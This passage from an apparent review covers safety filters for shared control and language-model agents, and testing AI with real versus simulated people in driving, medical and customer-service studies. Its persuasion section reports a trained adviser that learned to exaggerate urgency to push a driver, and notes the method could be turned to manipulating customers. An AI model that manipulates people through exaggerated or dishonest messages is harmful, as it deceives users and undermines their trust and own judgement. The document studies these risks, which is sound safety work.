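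Other studies of shared control have mostly found similar results. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) tested a controller that departs as little as possible from the user's intent. In a simulation with 66 participants, the controller improved performance, task load, trust and perceived control.

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, studied robots that blend a person's commands with an AI's. The blend can be unsafe even when both commands are safe. For example, if the person steers left around an obstacle and the AI steers right, the averaged command can send the robot into it. Guler and colleagues therefore applied barrier constraints after blending the commands, and participants who operated the robot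 in virtual reality reported more trust and less interference. By contrast, *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) found no statistically significant safety improvement when a barrier-based controller helped people steer a legged robot.

Assistance can also destabilise the loop if its limits depend on the operator's condition. For example, if a system adjusts its help to the operator's workload and the help changes that workload, the limits shift in response to the system's own actions. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) avoids this by calculating the limits from a model of the same operator without assistance and keeping the real system close to that model. The filter always has an acceptable action because the automation may disengage. Disengaging works for limiting workload, but it is a poor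 fallback for an operator who can't manage alone.

### Correcting a language model

Pandya and colleagues built a filter for language-model agents. Their main test was the driving task from the previous section, in which a model steers a car using a text description of its surroundings. Many existing safeguards for language models only detect and block bad outputs. Refusing to steer a moving car is unsafe, so this filter needs a fallback policy that can drive.

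They trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, to serve as both monitor and fallback policy. They first let each fallback policy drive the whole way:

| Policy | Training | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the car's true position | Outcomes in the simulator | 85.2% |
| Language model | The controller's choices, as correct answers | 81.9% |
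| **Pandya and colleagues' filter** | Outcomes in the simulator | 77.3% |
| Language model | Another language model's judgements | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | None for this task | 39.5% |

The filter performed nearly as well as the controller that knew the true positions, and far better than the best model without special training. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model and was allowed little reasoning here, so its 39.5 percent is a poor guide to what prompting alone can achieve now.

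Pandya and colleagues then used the filter as intended, letting it intervene only when its monitor predicted failure. Without retraining, the same filter gave the highest success rate with each of three Llama models that did the driving. It could work with all three because it takes the text description as input and doesn't need the driving model's latent state.

They compared it with a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. When this monitor stopped the run whenever it detected danger, few cars crashed, but no more reached the goal than without it. Adding the fallback policy that had scored 81.9 percent barely helped, because the monitor detected danger only one step before a crash, when even a good driver often couldn't avoid it. A monitor therefore has to account for what its fallback policy can still achieve, which is a good reason to train the two together.

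In an online shopping test, the filter had to keep a cart's total under $50 by removing up to five items. It succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while the untrained version of the small Llama model succeeded with five. With so few carts, this difference could easily be chance.

### When the fallback is advice

In a third test, the AI could only advise a driver, played by another language model. One version of this driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded particularly urgent, and otherwise deliberately chose a different action.

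| Adviser | Success with the ordinary driver | Success with the driver who heeds only urgent advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained, speaks only when the monitor predicts danger | 64.2% | 41.6% |
| Untrained, speaks at every step | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| Trained, speaks at every step | 84.9% | 53.3% |

Training raised success with the stubborn driver from 42.9 to 53.3 percent. This shows that a model can learn to influence outcomes through words alone, but the problem was much easier than it would be in a real car. The adviser's prompt included both the correct steering action and the fact that the driver would listen only to urgent advice, so the adviser only had to learn how to phrase the message.

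A score of 53.3 percent is weak given that help. An adviser that always wrote "This is very urgent" followed by the correct action would presumably have done much better. The low score may therefore be due more to the limits of a very small model than to the difficulty of the task.

The simulation also favours the adviser because its driver, unlike a person, never gets used to urgent messages. Even when the trained adviser issued messages only in response to predicted danger, it interrupted the stubborn driver at 72.4 percent of steps. Real drivers who heard so many urgent warnings might well begin to ignore them, which would change the action bound.

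No published study appears to have tested this kind of filter, with advice as its fallback, on real people. The closest is *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), a preregistered experiment with 114 participants. Each person watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. A voice assistant helped but didn't have time to mention every problem.

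One version of the assistant announced each problem in full, as in "drone 3, battery low". The other used a model of what the person already knew from a briefing, and shortened the message to "battery low" if the person could work out the rest. It used the time saved for other problems. People using the second version caught more problems, and caught them sooner.

This is encouraging for choosing messages with a model of the listener, but the experiment didn't test a safety filter, because the assistant had no fallback policy and the experimenters controlled what people knew. Simulations of listeners had also wrongly predicted that the people who knew most would benefit most. In the experiment, the largest gain came when people had heard about fewer of the problems in advance.

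People also need time to hear advice. *Timing the Message* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between giving a notification early and making it informative. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), drivers reacted faster to a simple alert than to a more informative message, but they also controlled the vehicle more abruptly when the simple alert was combined with signals through several senses. A filter's monitor would need to account for both effects, since a quick but violent swerve can cause a different accident.

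### When safe and unsafe situations look the same

A filter that works on a latent state can't distinguish two situations that the AI represents in the same way. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, demonstrated this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax overheated. It succeeded in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but failed in 85 percent of trials with only an ordinary camera, which doesn't show temperature.

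They call this an *estimation gap*, because the AI can't tell whether it is already in danger. In a *prediction gap*, the AI can detect a failure when it happens but can't predict it. Their example was a robot tilting an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A model using only camera images rated a spill as unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor, which could help reveal whether the bottle was full, the model made this mistake only once.

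Kim and colleagues reduced the estimation gap by using infrared images during training, although the robot had only the ordinary camera afterwards. To address the prediction gap, they made the filter more cautious the more often its predictions had been wrong. Both changes improved safety, but the robot also became more conservative.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measured how much caution a poor latent state forces on a filter. They sorted recorded actions into groups, or *cells*, with similar latent states and similar actions. If a cell contains 90 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the 10 only by also blocking the 90. They call the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells the *overlap*:

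$$D_0 = \frac{\text{safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe action}}{\text{all safe actions}}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe action must refuse at least this share of the safe ones. It has to refuse every mixed cell, and if it refuses no other safe actions, that share is exactly $D_0$. Practical filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap can be used to compare latent states but not to predict how often a deployed filter will refuse.

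The researchers tested three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal. A block stood in a random place, and only the camera images showed where. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2 percent of unsafe actions overall.

| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
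|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's model, trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The same kind of model, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate network, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37 percent of all runs and the block in 11 percent. With the separate network, these collision rates fell to 6 and 1 percent.

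The planner's model received images of the block but hardly represented it. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter based on the planner's model gave the same result for both scenes in every pair. The separate network distinguished the two scenes in 86 percent of the pairs.

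These results also show that a low average error rate can hide a high error rate for one kind of danger. All three filters met the 2 percent target, but the one based on the planner's model accepted 15.3 percent of the unsafe actions that involved the block. It still met the target because it accepted few of the unsafe actions that involved walls. Similarly, a chatbot filter could have a low overall error rate but miss most cases involving one vulnerable group of users.

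The study covered one maze and one planning model, with no person in the loop. Refusals also depend on the classifier that reads the latent state. When the same kind of classifier received the exact position of everything, it refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than it did with the separate network. Still, a separate safety network seems sensible if the AI's main model was trained for something else. It can recover information the main model discarded, but not information the sensors never recorded, which for an AI that talks to people includes much of the operator's internal state.

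A filter may also need to protect against different things for different people. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that accepts a new constraint at run time, given as an image of what to avoid. During training, the filter treats images from its own data as possible constraints, so it doesn't need retraining for each new one. This approach could relax the fixed definition of failure in Pandya and colleagues' filter, although a harmful conversation is harder to show in an image than a spill.

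### Persuasion and manipulation

A filter that works through advice has to change what people do, and the most effective message may not be honest. In the simulated car, the adviser was told to convince the driver, and its training rewarded safe outcomes without penalizing exaggeration. With the stubborn driver, it learned to stress the danger and write its recommendation in capital letters.

Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that malicious or reckless developers could misuse their approach to exploit users. The mathematics doesn't depend on what counts as failure. If a company defined failure as a customer leaving without buying anything, the same method would search for messages that keep customers from doing so.

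They are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, for three reasons. First, a filter considers all plausible human responses without estimating which are likely, and they think this makes its predictions harder to exploit for manipulation. Second, these responses include those of people underrepresented in the training data. Third, a secure filter that unauthorised parties can't remove could help detect and limit an AI that works against its users, though this would require standards and regulatory oversight.

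The first argument is weaker for advice than for physical control. If the set of possible responses is the same after every message, the AI gains nothing by persuading people. But then advice can't make an unsafe situation safe either, as the child and metal bowl example showed. Advice helps only if the analysis lets a message rule out some responses, which gives the AI a reason to choose the message that rules out the most. Suppose "please steer left" doesn't rule out the driver going straight into an obstacle, but "you are about to die, steer left" does. A filter that considers only the worst case will choose the second message, even if the driver would almost certainly have followed the first.

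Securing the filter against outsiders does not protect users from whoever defines its failure set, so the paper's call for oversight matters more than its technical replies.

Designers can make manipulation less likely by adding an honesty constraint. For example, a driving adviser could be allowed to call a situation urgent only when the monitor's predicted margin is small, which an auditor could check against the logs. In some situations no honest message would keep the driver safe, so the safe set would shrink and the system would need another fallback, such as automatic braking. A chatbot that gives advice about health or money has no margin in metres to check its warnings against, and it usually has no fallback like automatic braking.

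## Testing with real and simulated people in the loop

Proofs and safety filters depend on assumptions about the operator, so developers also need to test an AI with real or simulated people. These tests take more effort than scoring the AI on recorded inputs. In driving and medicine, the two kinds of test have often produced different results.

### Errors that appear only in a closed loop

Some models learn to drive by imitating recordings of human drivers. In an open-loop test, such a model sees one recorded moment at a time and predicts what the driver did next. If it makes a mistake, the test still continues from the next recorded moment, with the car where the human driver had put it. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the model steers it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a car that strays from expert driving may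 reach situations that are rare in the model's training data. Further mistakes are then more likely, and these *compounding errors* can end in a collision.

Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 1,000 wrong in familiar situations. Its open-loop score is 99.9 percent. Suppose also that after its first mistake it never gets back on course. The chance that it goes off course during a one-minute drive is

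$$1-(1-0.001)^{600} \approx 0.45,$$

and on average it spends about a quarter of the minute off course. A model with a 10 percent chance of recovering at each decision would spend only about 1 percent of the time off course. Both models have the same open-loop score, because the test never puts them off course.

A system can also create new situations without making an obvious mistake. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, give the example of a car that drives slightly too slowly. Over four seconds this hardly matters, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

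The third difference is that other people in a replayed recording don't react to the car being tested. If it cuts in front of another car, the recorded driver continues as before, while a real driver might brake or swerve. Replay can also make a car that keeps well away from everyone look better than it is, since it may never have to find a gap in traffic.

### Two driving benchmarks compared

Wang and colleagues collected published results for systems that had taken both an open-loop and a closed-loop test. The open-loop test, NAVSIM, asks a system to plan the next four seconds while the surrounding traffic follows its recorded paths. The score is

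$$\text{no collision} \times \text{on road} \times \frac{5\,(\text{time to collision}) + 2\,(\text{comfort}) + 5\,(\text{progress})}{12},$$

so causing a collision or leaving the road can bring it to zero. The closed-loop test, Bench2Drive, has 220 short routes in a driving simulator with traffic that reacts. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 0.42.

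An older open-loop measure, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop results across seven systems. The system with the smallest average distance had the second-lowest driving score.

NAVSIM did much better. Eight systems had complete results on both tests, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both:

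| System | NAVSIM score | Progress within NAVSIM | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

Three of the 28 pairs of systems changed order. SparseDriveV2 moved ahead of DriveSuprim in the ranking, and VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt both moved ahead of SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Across the eight systems, progress predicted the driving score better (0.83) than collision avoidance did (0.45), partly because every system scored at least 97.8 for avoiding collisions.

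Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's fall to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises as slow driving. This is doubtful because, in their own data, SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than either of the systems that overtook it. They also state that the scoring protocol behind these results reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score. Chance may have contributed, since the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs and most published scores come from a single run.

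A correlation of 0.90 makes NAVSIM useful for discarding weak designs with little computation. It is less useful for choosing between two strong designs, and it can't show how safe any design is. SafeDrive scored 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in NAVSIM but completed only 42 percent of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only eight systems, which differ in sensors and training data. The other drivers in Bench2Drive are programs, so a good result there still depends on how realistically they react.

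### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured the same kind of gap with real people. The trial tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a medical problem.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, the doctors agreed on the best course of action, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

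The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups could chat with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet search or their own knowledge. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

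| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | Not significantly different from people with a model |

In the control group, 47 percent of people named a relevant condition, according to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Their odds of doing so were 1.76 times higher than those of people who used a model. Access to a system that could name a relevant condition 19 times out of 20 therefore made people worse at this task.

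In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model, when people described the problem themselves. People then often left that condition out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were right, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

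Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Some people steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one seems to have held back a symptom to test the model's answer.

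A standard test would not have predicted these results. The researchers picked 236 exam questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a popular medical benchmark. The models usually reached 60 percent, the passing score for humans. But in several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it answered that scenario correctly.

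*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) offers an explanation. Exam questions present a case that a clinician has already organized, but a patient starts with a complaint and may not know which details matter. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, so a benchmark that supplies the history leaves out much of the work of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

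The trial is strong evidence about the pair because it was large, randomised and preregistered. But its participants were acting out a scenario, without the pain or worry of a real illness. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more fully, or less clearly.

### What newer models may change

The models in the trial date from 2024. Current models are far more capable, and may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but did not know whether people would benefit.

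No one seems to have directly repeated the trial with newer models yet. A similar trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. According to Veeva's trial listing, it compared people using the DeepSeek model with people using a search engine. Its results don't seem to be out yet.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on both exam-style questions and messages written the way patients write. They did so because an earlier study, which reported that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6 percent of emergencies, had forced the model to pick a lettered answer and kept it from asking questions. Patient-style messages make the test more realistic, but because they are fixed in advance, the test doesn't measure whether patients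 would misunderstand the reply.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur et al., 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system designed to take a medical history, with real patients. One hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90 percent of cases. This suggests that a system built for the purpose can get enough information from patients, avoiding the first of the two losses in Bean's trial. But the study had no control group, and the 90 percent figure describes only the AI's list, not what the patients understood or would have decided without a doctor.

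### How simulated users are built

Trials like these take time, so many developers replace the person with a simulated user. In the benchmark τ-bench, one language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop, and the AI under test plays the customer service agent. The customer receives a goal and some facts, such as a name and an order to return, and writes the first message. The agent can look up or change records as the two exchange messages. When the customer ends the conversation, a program checks whether the database is as it should be.

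A language model told only to act as a user tends to write long, cooperative messages. Developers can add a personality, or base the simulated user on a real conversation. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads such a conversation and summarises the person's goal, tone and behaviour. The simulated user receives this summary and takes the person's place. Developers can also train a model on the human side of many conversations.

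Hathidara and colleagues compare simulated users' writing with that of real people, using measures of vocabulary and the judgements of other language models. A simulated user that sounded human to the judges could still differ from people in its range of words, and when simulated users scored closely, their ranking could change depending on the judge. A safety test needs simulated users that cause the AI to fail as often as a human would, and one that sounds human may not do that.

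### Simulated customers against real ones

Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first kept the agent fixed (GPT-4o) and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Changing the simulated customer therefore shifted the result by about 9 points, which could easily decide which of two agents looks better.

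They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. To measure how well simulation predicted the results, they used a *calibration error*:

$$E = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl|p_i^{\text{human}} - p_i^{\text{sim}}\bigr|.$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. If the agent succeeds 10 points more often with people on half the attempts and 10 points less often on the rest, the averages are equal but the error is 10 points.

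Simulation was a worse guide for some groups than for others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was largest among people over 55, at 52.1 versus 33.4 percent, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences in success rate between countries were not significant.

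Part of the calibration error probably comes from the method. The researchers defined difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated attempts, then used the same five attempts as the simulated success rate. An agent that solves a task 20 percent of the time will fail all five attempts about a third of the time. Some of the "0 percent" tasks were therefore easier than that rate suggested, and even a perfect simulation would have appeared to underestimate the agent's success on them. This can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups did the same tasks.

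Conversations with simulated and real customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures from each group and blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of those with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with real ones. Real customers were more often the cause, for example through a misunderstanding. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might fix the agent's execution and never learn that the agent copes badly with confused customers.

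In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on all 165 airline and shopping tasks, using a newer agent, GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models simulated the user, up to 77.8 percent of the time.

The simulated customers were easier to serve than real ones. Only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's, and 49 percent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 percent of people's. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to redirect the conversation politely after a problem, whereas a person might complain. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

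A simulated user can behave unrealistically and still predict success rates fairly well. GPT-4o's style was among the least human, but its calibration error was 9.6 points, compared with 8.1 points when Zhou and colleagues compared separate groups of people. Much of that 8.1-point error is presumably chance, so it is a reasonable estimate of the lowest error a simulated user could achieve in this study.

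Both studies depend on the benchmark's automatic check of success, which often disagreed with the customers. People judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check successful, and 33 percent of those that passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check scores a correct refusal the same as a completed order, and it can reject a solution that satisfied the customer. So even with a perfectly simulated customer, a developer could not learn from this check whether real customers got what they needed.

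In medicine, simulation fared worse. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. People were no more likely to name the right conditions in the scenarios where simulated patients did.

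### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users can produce conversations much faster than human participants. Zhou and colleagues' 31 simulators could each attempt all 165 tasks, for a total of more than 5,000 conversations. Bean's trial with people produced 2,400 in almost eight weeks of data collection, after three pilot studies. Payments to its participants totaled only about £2,900, so time and preparation may be bigger obstacles than money for this kind of trial. Human participants also get tired. In the first pilot for *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), repeating the same tasks with four models fatigued participants, so the researchers used a single model in the next pilot.

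Simulated people also make tests easier to repeat. A developer can run the same simulated customers against an agent before and after a change, while a real person who has already done a task can't come to it fresh. Results still vary between runs, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points in Seshadri and colleagues' tests, so a developer needs to run each version several times.

Simulation also lets researchers study situations that would endanger people, such as a driver falling asleep or a patient leaving out a critical symptom. However, researchers have the least human data about these situations, so they can't easily check how realistic the simulation is. If a simulated patient comes to harm after saying something a real patient might say, the developer has found a problem worth fixing. But an absence of harm doesn't show that the system is safe, because the simulated patients may have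 behaved more sensibly than real ones would.

### What calibration against people achieves

Attempts to make simulated users more realistic by adjusting them to human data have had mixed results so far. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers had behaved and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its messages became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction, telling simulated customers to be less polite, which reduced the error for groups that the simulation had represented badly.

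Training on human conversations does not guarantee a solution either. On Zhou and colleagues' index, four models that other researchers had trained to play users or imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7. But none of the four had learned from people doing these tasks.

Calibration seems to work better when the human data come from nearly the same task. Hathidara and colleagues describe an earlier project, SimulatorArena, in which simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did, but only for maths tutoring and writing documents. Tennenholtz and colleagues' realistic simulated shoppers, described earlier, also dealt only with assistants that sold footwear. A developer who moves to a new product or new users will therefore probably need new human data.

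### A test design

The evidence supports using simulated users to search for failures and trials with people to estimate how often failures happen.

The design has to start with choosing an outcome to measure, which should be something the person does, such as the course of action a patient chooses or whether a driver stops in time. In Bean's trial, the models alone would have scored 95 percent, but people using them scored less than 35 percent. The trial also needs a control group without the AI. Without one, Bean's trial would not have shown that the models made people worse at naming conditions.

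The AI in the test should be the one that people will use. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compares the same versions of GPT in the standard ChatGPT app, in ChatGPT Health and through the API that researchers often use. The instructions, tools and safeguards around the model may differ between them, so results from one may not apply to the others.

When searching for failures, a developer should use several different simulated users and deliberately make some of them terse, impatient, mistaken or unwilling to reveal a symptom. Varying one behaviour at a time helps show which one causes a failure. The share of simulated conversations that fail does not directly measure risk, because the developer chose how many difficult users to include. The developer can then check whether each failure also occurs with real people, where it is safe to do so.

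Participants in the human trial should resemble the intended users, with enough people in each important group to report separate results. Reporting only the overall success rate of 45 percent for American customers would have hidden the gap between 52 and 33 percent in the oldest group. The tasks should also include cases where the AI is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions, and the invitation did not mention that the model would sometimes be wrong. The model helped overall, but the physicians also trusted it when they shouldn't have, which a trial with only correct advice would have missed.

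Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks, to check that the ranking holds. The smaller set can also correct the simulated success rate. Suppose simulated users attempt $N$ tasks and people attempt a random sample of $n$ of them. A combined estimate of the success rate with people is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{H}_n + c\,\bigl(\bar{S}_N - \bar{S}_n\bigr),$$

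where $\bar{H}_n$ is the success rate with people on the sample, and $\bar{S}_n$ and $\bar{S}_N$ are the simulated rates on the sample and on all the tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds with simulated users on 78 percent of 1,000 tasks. People try 100 of them and succeed on 64 percent, while the simulated rate for those 100 is 80 percent. The sample was slightly easier than average, so with $c = 0.5$ the estimate falls to 63 percent. It stays close to the human result however optimistic the simulation is.

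The best value of $c$ depends on how strongly the simulated and human results correlate across tasks. If the correlation is $\rho$ and there are many simulated tasks, using this value makes the human trial as precise as one $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times larger without simulation. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 human attempts give the precision of about 530, but with a correlation of 0.3, they give the precision of only 110. In Bean's trial, the simulated and human results for naming conditions were unrelated, so simulation would not have reduced the number of human attempts needed.

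Bean and colleagues suggest testing an AI on written scenarios first and moving towards real conditions only once those tests go well. Brodeur and colleagues' study shows one way to make that move. Safety supervisors watched every conversation between a patient and the AI live and could stop it if it met criteria set in advance. They never had to stop one, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out a rare disaster. The trial also covered only single conversations, so it cannot show how people will use the AI after several weeks.

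Finally, the developer has to test again when the AI changes, which can happen even during a trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), participants gained access to one new model on day 28 and another on day 35. The results are therefore useful for judging the general risk from access to the best models available at the time, but they can't be attributed to any one model. A developer who wants to approve a particular version has to keep it fixed until the trial ends.

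GPT-5.4 came out just before the main phase of the clinical text-to-SQL study, so the researchers put 45 fixed questions to the old and new models, five times each. The new model was better on every measure of accuracy and 44 percent faster on average, so they adopted it for the main study with healthcare professionals. This order was sensible because the quick test selected a model and the trial then measured how people did with it. The quick test alone would not be enough after a later update. A model that answers more accurately may also explain itself differently or ask fewer questions, and people could do worse with it despite its higher score.

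## What a finite number of trials can guarantee

If an AI and its operators complete a trial without a failure, their true failure rate could still be above zero, but the size of the trial limits how high it could be.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out values of $p$ that would make such a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The largest remaining value satisfies

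$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the *rule of three*, if a system completes 300 trials with no failures, its failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. In the study of the medical system AMIE described earlier, supervisors did not have to stop any of 100 conversations, which is compatible with needing to stop up to 3 percent of conversations.

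A single failure raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so even a good system can easily miss the target. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has a 78 percent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials.

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The true frequency can be well below $3/n$, which is an upper limit and not an estimate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If testing detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to $6/n$. A chatbot's failures can go undetected because it may receive no sign that it has harmed someone.

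### Testing the same people repeatedly

Thirty people with ten sessions each also make 300 trials, but these are not independent. Someone who misreads an alert once is more likely to misread it again. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two sessions with the same person, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always end the same way. With $m$ sessions per person, the variance of the average result is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be with independent trials. Dividing by this factor gives the effective number of trials:

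$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{300}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} \approx 55 \quad\text{for } \rho = 0.5.$$

The limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent. More sessions with the same people would hardly help, because the effective number of sessions cannot exceed $30/0.5 = 60$. Recruiting 300 people for one session each would restore the 1 percent limit.

The correction is approximate but close. In the worst pattern with this correlation, a few people fail in about half of their sessions and nobody else ever fails. An exact calculation for that case gives 5.0 percent.

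Researchers can't estimate $\rho$ from a study without failures, because every session ended the same way. They have to take the value from another study or assume the worst case, $\rho = 1$. The 300 sessions then count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit is 10 percent.

### Conformal prediction

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. *Conformal prediction* uses the size of a model's errors to put a margin around its next prediction. Suppose a model predicts how long drivers take to brake after an alert, and nine drivers took longer than predicted by these amounts, in seconds:

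$$0.1,\; 0.2,\; 0.3,\; 0.4,\; 0.5,\; 0.6,\; 0.7,\; 0.9,\; 1.4.$$

An engineer who wants a margin that is large enough 80 percent of the time sorts the $N$ errors and takes the $k$-th smallest, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a miss:

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8.$$

The eighth-smallest error is 0.9 seconds, so if the model predicts 1.0 second for a tenth driver, the system should allow 1.9 seconds. The tenth driver's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10, so it has an 80 percent chance of being among the eight smallest. This is true even if the model is poor, although the margin will then need to be wider.

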